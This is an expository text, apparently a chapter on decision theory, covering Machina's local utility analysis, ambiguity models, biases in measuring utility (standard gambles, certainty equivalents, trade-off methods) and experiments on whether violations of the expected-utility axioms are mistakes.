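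Going from A to B and going from C to D both move ten percentage points of probability from $1M to $5M and one point from $1M to nothing. Moving the ten points raises V by about 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 in both cases. Moving the one point lowers V by about 0.01 × 2 = 0.020 at A but only 0.01 × 1.11 = 0.011 at C, so she turns down the exchange at A and accepts it at C. The exact changes in V differ from these estimates by 0.00005, because B is close to A and D is close to C.

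Expected utility required U($1M)/U($5M) to be above 10/11 for the first choice and below it for the second. The ratio from her local utility function is 0.93 at A and 0.88 at C, and it crosses 10/11 when the chance of winning something is one half. Bardsley (1993) notes in *Local utility functions* that the local function is not invariant under large changes in risk, so it is a reliable guide only to small changes.

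### Results that survive without independence

We can still analyze large changes by breaking them into small ones. Machina takes a straight path from one lottery to another, values each small step with the local utility function at that point, and adds up the values. The total is the exact difference in V between the two lotteries. If every step has positive value under its local utility function, the person must prefer the lottery at the end of the path to the one at the start.

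This argument extends three standard results to anyone with smooth preferences. A person always prefers a stochastically dominating lottery if and only if all her local utility functions increase with the outcome. She dislikes every increase in risk that leaves the average unchanged if and only if all of them are concave, meaning that their slopes fall as the outcome rises. One person is more risk averse than another if and only if her local utility function is more concave at every lottery, as measured by the usual Arrow–Pratt ratio, −U″/U′. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends the second result to outcomes with several dimensions.

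The person in the example passes the first two tests. Her local utilities are always 0, 1 + s and 1.15 + s, so more money is always better, and the first million always adds more utility than the next four. A second person, whose R for $5M is 1.3 instead of 1.15, gains twice as much as she does at every lottery when a point of probability moves from $1M to $5M, and loses the same amount as she does when it moves from $1M to nothing. He is therefore less risk averse everywhere, and he chooses B and D.

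These results also answer the objection that anyone who violates independence can be tricked into giving money away. If all her local utility functions are increasing, she never chooses a lottery over one that dominates it. Because V ranks all lotteries in a single order, a sequence of such choices also can't leave her with a lottery dominated by the one she started with. Machina later replied to a separate objection, that she might abandon her plans once part of the uncertainty is resolved.

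### Hypothesis II and fanning out

Smoothness alone is compatible with both Allais's choices and the opposite ones. To predict which violations people will commit, Machina added an assumption, Hypothesis II, about how the local utility function changes. Under this hypothesis, if one lottery stochastically dominates another, the local utility function at the better lottery is at least as concave at every outcome. This means that people are at least as cautious about small changes when their overall prospects are better.

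In the triangle, better lotteries lie up and to the left, and more concave utilities make indifference curves steeper. Hypothesis II therefore implies that the curves are steeper towards the upper left than towards the lower right, like the ribs of a fan. In the quadratic example the slope is (1 + s)/0.15, which is 13.3 at A and 7.4 at C. The slope stays the same straight up the triangle, because s depends only on the chance of winning nothing, and this is consistent with Hypothesis II.

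Machina used this one assumption to explain four kinds of violation. In the common-consequence problem, replacing a shared chance of $1M with the same chance of nothing moves both lotteries to the right, where flatter curves favour the riskier option. In the common-ratio problem, scaling down the chances of winning also moves the lotteries towards the right-hand corner. The person in the example prefers $1M for certain (score 1.500) to a 90% chance of $5M (1.440), but she prefers a 9% chance of $5M (0.108) to a 10% chance of $1M (0.105).

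The third violation is that people react strongly to changes in the probability of unlikely, extreme outcomes. At A, where the probability of winning nothing is zero, a person needs 13.3 percentage points of probability moved from $1M to $5M to make up for one point moved from $1M to nothing. At C, where winning nothing is the most likely result, 7.4 points are enough. Hypothesis II also explains the utility evaluation effect, in which a person's measured utility curve depends on the probability the analyst uses in the questions.

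Hypothesis II also has practical consequences. At a conference where Machina presented his theory, the economist Kenneth Arrow raised the example of a nuclear accident. Suppose the accident would cost a person a certain sum. If that sum rises by a dollar, the probability of the accident must fall by some amount to leave her no worse off. Under expected utility, this reduction is proportional to the probability, so it must be twice as large when the risk is 2% as when it is 1%. Under Hypothesis II, it rises less than proportionately, so an agency that measured the reduction at 1% and doubled it would overstate what she requires at 2%.

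### Evidence against universal fanning out

In his 1983 chapter, Machina considered Hypothesis II substantially confirmed by the evidence then available, much of which came from problems close to Allais's. He had also proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to the general form of the common-consequence effect, so any reliable effect in the opposite direction counts directly against it.

Many reverse effects have since appeared, both in the published Allais designs and in the 2026 study by McGranaghan and colleagues. In the triangle, a reverse effect means the indifference curves are flatter next to the sure prize than near the lower right-hand corner, the opposite of fanning out. The 2026 study also found a preference for mixtures, which the person in the quadratic example cannot have. Her formula adds the square of s, which makes her surface curve upwards, so a mixture never scores higher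 than both of its parts.

These findings are evidence against Hypothesis II, but they are compatible with local utility functions. If we put a minus sign in front of the squared term, the curves fan in and the person likes mixtures. However, this change also reverses the common-ratio effect, whereas the 2026 study found a modest common-ratio preference in the usual direction. A smooth V that fits all three results would have to be more complicated.

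Defenders of expected utility had objected that without independence the theory would predict almost nothing, and Hypothesis II was Machina's best answer. If the hypothesis holds only in part of the triangle, an analyst needs another way to predict how a person's local utility function changes from one lottery to the next. Machina accepted this possibility, writing that if his approach led to experiments that required still newer models, it would have served its purpose.

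### Choices that no smooth function describes

V depends only on the probabilities of the final outcomes, so it can't explain why people reverse their choice in the disease problem when the wording changes. It also can't explain why most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose a dominated lottery in one problem, unless some local utility function decreases with money. Machina thought the 1979 version of prospect theory was unacceptable as a descriptive theory because it predicts that people will choose dominated lotteries, but most of those participants chose one. Smooth preferences better describe someone who has understood the options.

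A further limit concerns kinks, where a small gain and a small loss have effects of different sizes. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, distinguishes two types. The first occurs at a particular amount of money. For example, someone who crosses into a higher tax bracket keeps less of each further dollar, so her utility for pre-tax income has a kink at the boundary. Smooth preferences can include this type, because V can be smooth in the probabilities even if the local utility function has a kink at some amount. They can include loss aversion around a fixed reference point for the same reason.

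The second type depends on how the payoffs in a lottery compare with each other, and rank-dependent theories such as cumulative prospect theory produce it everywhere. A sure $30 is the same as a coin flip that pays $30 on heads and $30 on tails. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount but gives a 50% chance of the better result a weight of 0.42. Adding a dollar to only one of the payments makes it the better result, so the lottery's value rises by 0.42, whichever payment it is. Adding a dollar to both raises the value by 1, although the separate effects sum to only 0.84. In expected utility and in Machina's smooth theory, the effects of very small changes must add up.

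The kink also makes her dislike tiny bets. If she could win or lose a dollar on the coin, the gain would get a weight of 0.42 and the loss a weight of 0.58. A smooth theory can explain this at $30 only if her local utility happens to have a kink there. Machina cites work by Chew, Karni and Safra showing that many local-utility results apply to rank-dependent preferences despite the kinks, but that results about changes in the payoffs usually don't. In their experiments, Bernheim and Sprenger looked for a jump in weights when two prizes change rank, which is a kink of the second type. They didn't find one, which favours the smooth theory on this point.

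### Independence in separate regions

Chew and Epstein (1989) contrast Machina's approach, which imposes smoothness, with research that weakens particular axioms. In *From Local Utility to Neural Networks*, Ke and Zhao (2023) object that nobody has said which axioms a person's choices must satisfy for a smooth V to exist. They add that a general smooth V does not give a simple explanation of why people choose as they do, and that it is unclear how to estimate one from data.

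Ke and Zhao's alternative starts from the idea that independence may be reasonable when all the lotteries are nearly alike. Someone drawn to a sure $1M might not mind swapping it for a lottery that still pays $1M with probability 98.7% and otherwise pays $1.5M or $500,000. But Ke and Zhao can't require independence to hold in a neighbourhood of every lottery, because it would then hold everywhere. They instead require only that each lottery z have a neighbourhood in which mixing any two lotteries with z itself never changes their ranking.

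They prove that this condition, together with the usual ordering and continuity axioms, divides the set of lotteries into regions within which independence holds. In general no smooth V represents such preferences, because the surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases. A slightly stronger condition guarantees a continuous V made of finitely many flat pieces.

The Allais example still works if ½s² is replaced with the larger of 0.25s and 0.75s − 0.25. The scores of A, B, C and D become 1.5, 1.4975, 0.1375 and 0.14, so the person still chooses A and D. She now has only two utility functions, one for lotteries with more than a 50% chance of winning something and one for the rest. An analyst could measure each function with standard gambles, as long as the lotteries used to measure it all fell on the same side of the 50% boundary.

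Functions of this kind are also the ones a common type of neural network computes, so Ke and Zhao suggest estimating preferences with standard machine-learning methods. They think such a network would quite likely predict choices much better than traditional economic models. Even an accurate network would bring back the problem of choosing among many utility functions if it had many regions.

### Machina's urns with three prizes

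Theories of ambiguity also use rank dependence. In David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, a person gives each event E a weight W(E), and the weights of separate events need not add up like probabilities. This is enough to explain the choices people typically make between Ellsberg's bets. In 2009 Machina described bets that challenge Schmeidler's theory in the same way that Ellsberg's challenged Savage's.

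Siniscalchi (2008) sets out one of these problems in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*. We can picture an urn with 100 balls. Fifty are numbered 1 or 2 and the other fifty are numbered 3 or 4, with the mix unknown in each half.

| Bet | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Second | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Third | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
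| Fourth | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

If you read the payments from right to left, the first bet turns into the fourth and the second into the third. Nothing the person knows about the urn distinguishes the two directions. So if she prefers the second bet to the first, she has the same reason to prefer the third to the fourth.

Choquet expected utility forbids this. With U($0) = 0, it gives each bet the score

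W(at least $4,000) × U($4,000) + W($8,000) × [U($8,000) − U($4,000)].

The first two bets pay at least $4,000 on the same balls, 1, 2 and 3. They differ only in whether ball 2 or ball 3 pays $8,000, so preferring the second bet requires W(3) > W(2). The last two bets also pay at least $4,000 on the same balls, now 2, 3 and 4, so preferring the third bet requires W(2) > W(3). No weights satisfy both conditions.

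L'Haridon and Placido (2010) tested these bets in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*. Over 70% of their participants violated tail-separability, the part of the sure-thing principle that Choquet expected utility retains. Under tail-separability, if two bets share their best or worst results, those results should not affect the choice between them. Participants choosing at random would violate this rule half the time, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. But random choice doesn't explain the common pattern Siniscalchi reports, which was to prefer the second and third bets.

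In those two bets, only one of the unknown mixes matters. The second bet pays $4,000 on balls 1 and 2 alike, so the person needs to worry only about the mix of 3s and 4s. In the first bet both mixes matter, though each makes less difference. Siniscalchi's model expresses a preference for concentrating the ambiguity in one place. It starts from an average utility based on equal probabilities and subtracts a penalty for each half of the urn:

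½[√(1 + g) − 1],

where g is a quarter of the difference in utility between the two balls in that half. If the utilities of $0, $4,000 and $8,000 are 0, 2 and 4, every bet has an average of 2. In the first bet g is ½ in both halves, so the penalties add up to 0.225. In the second g is 0 in one half and 1 in the other, for a total of 0.207. The second bet therefore scores higher, and by symmetry the third beats the fourth. With a different penalty function, however, the same model produces the opposite choices or indifference, so it accommodates the result without predicting it.

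Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido showed that maxmin expected utility and the smooth ambiguity model with concave φ also can't produce the common pattern. This problem couldn't have shown up in Ellsberg's bets because they have only two possible payments. Dillenberger (2015) explains that with three, a person may mind ambiguity between the two better payments less than ambiguity between the two worse ones. In 2014 Machina added another example in which four leading models all predict indifference between two bets, according to *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment*.

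### A ranking without a single utility function

Even when the probabilities are known, it is hard to measure the utility of someone with a smooth V. She ranks all lotteries consistently, but she has no single utility for $1M, because it depends on the lottery around which we measure it.

Suppose an analyst uses the standard gamble on the person in the quadratic example, setting the utility of nothing at 0 and of $5M at 1. She is indifferent between $1M for certain and a 92.9% chance of $5M, so the analyst records U($1M) = 0.93. Another analyst finds that she is indifferent between a 10% chance of $1M and an 8.8% chance of $5M, which gives U($1M) = 0.88. Both measured her preferences accurately, but the first would wrongly choose C over D for her, and the second would wrongly choose B over A. Averaging the two numbers would give about 0.904, which would also lead to choosing B over A.

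To choose well for her, an analyst could measure her utilities near the lotteries she will face, and measure them again if her prospects change much. The analyst could instead estimate V itself, but that takes more questions. Expected utility requires one number for each outcome, and the quadratic form in the example requires two, R and S. Machina's more general quadratic form requires a number for every pair of outcomes. Without some restriction on V's shape, the analyst could need a new utility function at every lottery.

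## Utility curves that change with the method of measurement

Decision analysts have had the same trouble with real clients as the two imaginary analysts who recorded utilities of 0.93 and 0.88 for the same person's $1M. A client's measured utility curve depends on the probabilities used in the questions and on whether the client answers with an amount, a percentage or a choice.

### The fractile method

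The fractile method builds a utility curve for money out of certainty equivalents. As Machina describes it, the analyst picks a top prize M, sets U(0) = 0 and U(M) = 1, and chooses one probability p to use in every question. The first three questions are:

1. What sure amount c₁ is exactly as good as a chance p of M, and otherwise nothing? Under expected utility, U(c₁) = p.
2. What sure amount c₂ is exactly as good as a chance p of c₁, and otherwise nothing? Its utility is p × p.
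3. What sure amount c₃ is exactly as good as a chance p of M, and otherwise c₁? Its utility is p + (1 − p)p.

If p is 1/2, these amounts have utilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Further questions about neighbouring points give the amounts for the eighths, then the sixteenths. An analyst who uses p = 1/3 will get different points, but under the theory both sets must lie on the same curve.

Karmarkar (1974), in *The effect of probabilities on the subjective evaluation of lotteries*, found that subjects' utility curves changed with the probability p used to measure them. According to Machina, three of the four subjects had curves that rose markedly with p. The fourth subject's curves for p = 3/4 and p = 9/10 both lay above the curve for p = 1/2 but crossed each other once. Machina calls this tendency of the curves to rise with p the utility evaluation effect.

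The lower part of the pattern follows from the common-ratio effect. Suppose c₁ is as good as a 50% chance of M. Under independence, a 50% chance of c₁ is as good as a 25% chance of M. But a person with a common-ratio preference prefers the 25% chance of M, so its certainty equivalent is higher than c₂, the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of c₁. An analyst who uses p = 1/4 therefore assigns utility 1/4 to a larger amount than an analyst who uses p = 1/2, and draws a lower curve.

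Four subjects is a small sample, and a later study by Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville supports only half of the pattern. For most of their participants, the 25% curve was below the 50% curve in the region where utilities were around 1/4. But the 75% curve was below the 50% curve for as many participants as it was above. Hypothesis II implies both halves of the pattern, so the failure to find the second half is further evidence against applying the hypothesis everywhere.

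### One person, three curves

Probability weighting can produce the effect even in someone whose true utility curve is a straight line. Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount, but weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for gains, with γ = 0.61. She gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186, a 50% chance 0.421, and a 90% chance 0.712. The table shows her answers to the three fractile questions when M is $1,000, and the utility the analyst records for each.

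| Probability used | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $186: 0.10 | $35: 0.01 | $338: 0.19 |
| 50% | $421: 0.50 | $177: 0.25 | $664: 0.75 |
| 90% | $712: 0.90 | $507: 0.81 | $917: 0.99 |

Her true utility for $186 is 0.186, so the 10% questions give too low a value. All the points in that row lie below the straight line, so the analyst concludes that she likes risk. The points in the other two rows lie above the line, so the analyst concludes that she dislikes risk, strongly so in the last row.

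These curves lead to different advice. Suppose she must choose between $450 for certain and an even chance of $1,000. On the 10% curve $450 has a utility below 0.28, so the analyst recommends the gamble, whose expected utility is 0.5. On the 50% curve $450 has a utility above 0.5, so the analyst recommends the sure amount. She would take the $450 herself, because the gamble is worth only $421 to her. Yet an analyst who knew her true utilities and maximised their expected value would tell her to gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 and the utility of $450 is 0.45.

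The formula also implies a large gap between the 50% and 75% curves. It predicts that she will value a 75% chance of $1,000 at $568, so the 75% curve reaches a utility of 0.75 at an amount nearly $100 lower than the 50% curve does. McCord and de Neufville's participants showed no such gap on average.

### Naming an amount or naming a chance

An analyst can fix the chance and ask for the equivalent sure amount, or fix the sure amount and ask for the equivalent chance, as in the standard gamble. If the woman finds $421 exactly as good as a 50% chance of $1,000, she should answer "50%" when asked what chance of $1,000 is as good as $421. This holds whatever weight she gives to a 50% chance. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), by Hershey and Schoemaker, reports four experiments that tested for this consistency, in which people's answers differed systematically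 between the two methods.

Probability weighting can't explain the difference by itself, but the reference point might. If the analyst names $421 at the start, the respondent may think of it as already hers. The gamble then offers a gain of $579 or a loss of $421. With the 1992 probability weights for gains and losses, if she counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, she will ask for about a 70% chance of winning. The analyst records a utility of 0.70 for an amount that had a utility of 0.50 when she answered in dollars.

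Another explanation is that people focus more on the quantity they are asked to state. Someone who must name a probability thinks harder about the risk and so asks for better odds.

This kind of attention may also explain preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They used pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a smaller chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $40 over a 30% chance of $130, yet value the first at $34 and the second at $45.

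Taken at face value, those answers form a cycle. She prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, finds the riskier one exactly as good as $45, prefers $45 to $34, and finds $34 exactly as good as the safer bet. Giving up independence doesn't explain the cycle, because Machina's V still ranks every lottery in a single order. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with real payments, and the reversals persisted.

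Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that people's apparent attitude to risk can change completely with the method of measurement. They gave 158 students Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries over $3,000 and $4,000. The most common pattern was the common-ratio effect when students chose between lotteries, ranking by average payment when they named selling prices, and favouring the safer lottery in both pairs when they rated each lottery on a scale from a sad face to a happy one. No student showed the common-ratio effect in all three tasks. The prizes were hypothetical, and the students saw the lotteries side by side only when choosing, so the setting may explain some of the difference.

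Two analysts may get different answers even if both ask for certainty equivalents. In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues found that the options on offer strongly influenced the amount people judged equivalent to a lottery. The list of sure amounts an analyst offers may therefore help determine the answer.

### Standard gambles and time trade-offs in health

These discrepancies matter in health economics. Health agencies often compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by the utility of the patient's state of health, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

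Researchers measure the utility of a health state in two main ways. In a standard gamble, the respondent compares, for example, ten years in the state with a gamble between ten healthy years and immediate death, and says what chance of the healthy years would make the two equally good. In a time trade-off, the respondent says how many healthy years would be as good as ten years in the state. If the answer is seven, the state gets a utility of 0.7. Standard gambles usually give higher utilities than time trade-offs.

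Each method has its own source of bias. A time trade-off involves no risk, so probability weights can't affect it, but it assumes that every extra year of life is worth the same. Suppose a person's utility for healthy years is the number of years raised to the power 0.8, so later years matter somewhat less to her, and being in the state reduces the value of any lifespan by a quarter. The correct utility of the state is 0.75. In the time trade-off, she gives up about three of the ten years, and the researcher records 0.70. In the standard gamble, if she treats the ten years in the state as her reference point and has the 1992 weights and loss aversion, she demands about a 95% chance of full health, and the researcher records 0.95.

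A treatment that restores such a patient to full health then gains 0.30 quality-adjusted years per year of life on one measure and 0.05 on the standard gamble. An agency with a fixed budget might fund the treatment if it uses the first measure and refuse if it uses the standard gamble. It might do the opposite for a treatment that extends life without curing the condition, because each added year counts for 0.95 on the standard gamble and 0.70 on the other measure.

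### Comparing lotteries with lotteries

In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), McCord and de Neufville listed three faults in the usual methods of measuring utility. The curve depends on the probabilities in the questions. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early bias can grow. The range of outcomes and the reference point also keep changing. In their alternative, each question compares one simple lottery with another, never with a sure amount, and no question depends on an earlier answer.

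For example, the analyst could ask what chance of $1,000 is as good as a 50% chance of $421. If the answer is q, then 0.5 × U($421) = q, so U($421) = 2q. This method works if people follow expected utility when every option is risky and depart from it only when one option is certain.

Comparing one gamble with another may not work if people distort all probabilities. The woman with the straight utility line values a 50% chance of $421 at $177, the same value she gives a 9% chance of $1,000. The analyst divides 9% by 50% and records a utility of 0.18 for $421. Her true utility is 0.42, so this estimate is too low by 0.24, while the 0.50 from her certainty equivalent was too high by only 0.08.

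Whether lottery equivalents are a good repair therefore depends on what is wrong with the original answers. McCord and de Neufville reported experimental support for their procedure. The economists Andreoni and Sprenger also found that expected utility does well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of their subjects. They strongly rejected prospect theory's probability weighting and found a direct preference for certainty to be the simplest explanation. If they are right, lottery equivalents remove most of the problem, and the woman in the example is not typical.

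### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a method that works even if people distort every probability. The analyst picks an uncertain event, a starting outcome x₀, and two reference outcomes, r and a better one R. The person then names the outcome x₁ that makes these two gambles equally good:

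- x₁ if the event happens, and r if it doesn't
- x₀ if the event happens, and R if it doesn't.

So she says how large an improvement in one case makes up for getting r instead of R in the other. The analyst next replaces x₀ with x₁ and asks for an x₂ that restores the balance, and so on. If she gives the event a weight s and its failure to happen a weight t, her answers imply

s[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] = t[U(R) − U(r)]

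s[U(x₂) − U(x₁)] = t[U(R) − U(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and s cancels:

U(x₂) − U(x₁) = U(x₁) − U(x₀).

The outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are therefore equally spaced in utility, and the analyst never needs to know s or t. If the event is heads on a coin toss, x₀ is $200, and the reference outcomes are $0 and $100, the woman with the straight utility line names about $338 and then $475. Without probability weighting, her steps would be $100 instead of $138, but the steps are equal either way, so the analyst correctly concludes that her utility is a straight line.

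The weights must stay the same from one question to the next. Under cumulative prospect theory, this requires both reference outcomes to be worse than every x, or both to be better, so that the ranking never changes. The outcomes must also be all gains or all losses. If people's utilities change with the whole lottery, as Machina's theory allows, the terms may not cancel.

Wakker and Deneffe tested the method with 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. With the first disease, the usual operation would give them five years to live and a new one only two. With the second disease, the usual operation would give them six years, and they said how many years the new one would have to offer to be equally good. The researchers put each answer into the next question, four times in all. They gave no exact probabilities. They then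 measured the same people's utilities with certainty equivalents and, for 20 of them, standard gambles. These are the averages:

| Trade-off utility | Years by trade-off | Years by certainty equivalent | Standard-gamble utility of the trade-off years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.88 |

If people followed expected utility theory, the two columns of years would match, and the last column would be the same as the first. Instead, people look more cautious when they name certainty equivalents, and much more cautious in the standard gamble.

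In a second experiment, on investments whose returns depended on an election, the trade-off method gave a utility curve for money with nearly the same shape as the curve for years of life. Certainty equivalents and standard gambles still made people look more cautious about years than about money. An analyst who assumed expected utility would have concluded from these answers that extra years lose their value faster than extra money. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the two utilities curve similarly, and that people depart further from expected utility when their lives are at stake.

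This interpretation fits the results, but the experiments can't confirm that the trade-off curve is the true one. The trade-off questions always came first, and each answer was used to set the next question, which is the chaining that McCord and de Neufville had tried to avoid. The questions were also hard. Wakker and Deneffe dropped nine people from the first experiment for incomplete or incoherent answers, and four more because no lifespan was long enough to balance their last gamble. An analyst can check for errors by repeating the sequence with different reference outcomes, which should produce the same spacing, and discussing any mismatch with the client.

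The method is also awkward for health states because it needs outcomes, such as years or dollars, that the analyst can vary until the two gambles balance. There may be no condition exactly as far above blindness as blindness is above some other condition. In the standard gamble the analyst needs to vary only the probability, which helps explain why health researchers use it despite its bias.

### Correcting the answers

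An analyst who already has standard-gamble answers can try to remove the bias from them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, point out that decision analysts traditionally use expected utility both to interpret the client's answers and to calculate the best decision. Bleichrodt and his colleagues keep it for the calculation but interpret the answers with prospect theory.

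For certainty equivalents of gains, the correction replaces each probability with its weight. The woman's answers of $186, $421 and $712 then get utilities of 0.19, 0.42 and 0.71 instead of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, which is her straight line. In a standard gamble the correction must also allow for loss aversion. If the sure outcome is the reference point and the person names a chance p, then

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p)],

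where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. Her answer of 70% becomes a utility of 0.42, in agreement with her certainty equivalent. An answer of 90% becomes 0.65.

In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. This is good evidence that prospect theory describes the average difference between the answers, but both methods can still be wrong about a particular person even when they agree after a correction. Suppose another woman gives probabilities their correct weights, and names $421 as the equivalent of an even chance of $1,000 because her utility really flattens out. Her U($421) is 0.50, and the correction wrongly reduces it to 0.42. If she asks whether to take a sure $450 or the gamble, the corrected figures may lead the analyst to recommend the gamble, which she is right to refuse.

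Trade-off questions can distinguish these two women, because the second needs larger and larger steps while the first always needs the same step. But the analyst must still decide what to do with the first woman's weights. She prefers the $450, and the analyst will recommend the gamble only by treating her weight of 0.42 for an even chance as an error. Putting trade-off utilities into an expected-utility calculation involves the same judgement, since that discards the weights too. Wakker and Deneffe accept this because they take expected utility as the right standard for decisions. Someone who agrees with Allais could reply that the first woman values the guarantee, and that the analyst has left out part of what she wants.

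The correction also assumes that an analyst can separate the utility in a choice from the weight. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that evidence from several areas of psychology shows this assumption is too simple, because people's evaluations of outcomes and of their likelihood depend on each other. If a person gives a small risk more weight because the possible outcome is death, a weight estimated from bets on money is the wrong one for correcting her answers about surgery.

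Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction for cases where the analyst can't resolve the biases with the client. In an interview, the woman could see that her answers imply different utilities and say which of them she wants to keep. A health agency with thousands of completed questionnaires can't ask the respondents. If it applies the correction, it decides for them that part of their reluctance to risk death was a mistake.

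## Whether the violations are mistakes

A health agency that corrects its respondents' answers would have a better justification if the respondents agreed, on seeing the conflict, that they had made a mistake. Savage agreed in his own case. When Allais presented his lotteries to him in Paris in May 1952, Savage gave the pair of answers that violates his own principle. He later reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He knew it was odd to say this about a preference, since preferences are subjective, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

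Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a mistake in that sense, as a violation the person would not stand by after understanding what the axiom and her own choices imply. To apply the definition, an experimenter has to confront people with their choices, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenter does it.

### Arguing with people about Allais's lotteries

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with hypothetical prizes. People who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common response.

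A replication published in 2023 used real payments and 147 participants at the University of Osnabrück. The 60 participants who initially violated the principle read Savage's argument, and 32 of them stopped violating the principle. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them began to violate it. Because these switches nearly cancelled out, the number of violators rose only from 60 to 61, about 41% each time. This stable total doesn't show that people had settled views, since 65 of them changed sides.

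The direction of the violations did change. At first, the difference between the two directions was small enough to be due to chance. Afterwards, 50 people gave Allais's answers and 11 gave the reverse. Savage's argument persuaded most of those who had given the reverse answers, but fewer than half of those who had given Allais's.

Suggestible participants would produce some of this shift, since they were given no argument for the reverse answers. Obedience to the experimenter can't fully explain it, though, because Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers to adopt his answers, while Allais's persuaded 36%. The best candidates for Allais's reasonable violators are the 17 people who gave his answers both before and after reading the case against those answers, though some of them may not have understood the argument.

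### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck started with the axioms instead of the lotteries. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, a set of rules in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. To check whether people would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence, for example, ranks two mixtures in the reverse order of the lotteries that went into them.

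In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of participants selected independence as a rule, and 14% selected its opposite. The participants then chose between lotteries, and 75% of those who had selected independence violated it at least once. The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The researchers later repeated the experiment online with 500 people. The table gives shares of violations, and one person could commit several.

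| Rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory (96 violations) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory (29) | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, across all six axioms, people changed their lottery choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but warn against generalising. The case is much weaker for independence, because people online were just as willing to change their lottery choices to fit its opposite, a rule hardly anyone has a reason to want, as to fit independence itself. Some of them were evidently changing their choices to fit whatever rule they had selected.

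Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people revising their choices favoured the real axiom over its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. They confirmed the result for the second rule with 451 new participants. For independence and the remaining axioms, they found no evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes.

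People don't necessarily stand by those violations. Stochastic dominance was the most popular axiom, yet participants left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved, and few of them can have wanted a lottery with worse chances at every level. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often fail to see the conflict when an axiom involves mixtures of lotteries. Tiredness probably matters too. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

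In the online experiment, people with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their lotteries in fewer conflicts than people with below-average scores (27% versus 36%) and dropped independence in more (30% versus 17%). If violations of independence were mistakes, careful thinkers should be the most likely to correct them. The result is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection leads people to accept the axiom.

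### A design that shows the reasons for violating

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favours the axioms. An axiom looks attractive next to its nonsensical opposite, and coloured circles give no hint of why anyone might want to break it. Also, only people who had both selected an axiom and violated it got the chance to reconsider. Herweg and colleagues therefore dropped the opposite rules, let everyone revise everything, and used lotteries that give people a reason to violate the axioms. This is one of them:

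| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first dominates. Someone who picks the first may still get nothing in a case where the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads regretting that choice might pick the second lottery on purpose.

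Herweg and colleagues' main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms. The axiom closest to the sure-thing principle was branch independence. It requires that people's choice between two lotteries stay the same when a payoff the lotteries share is changed. Only 40% of participants wanted to follow it, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study. Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

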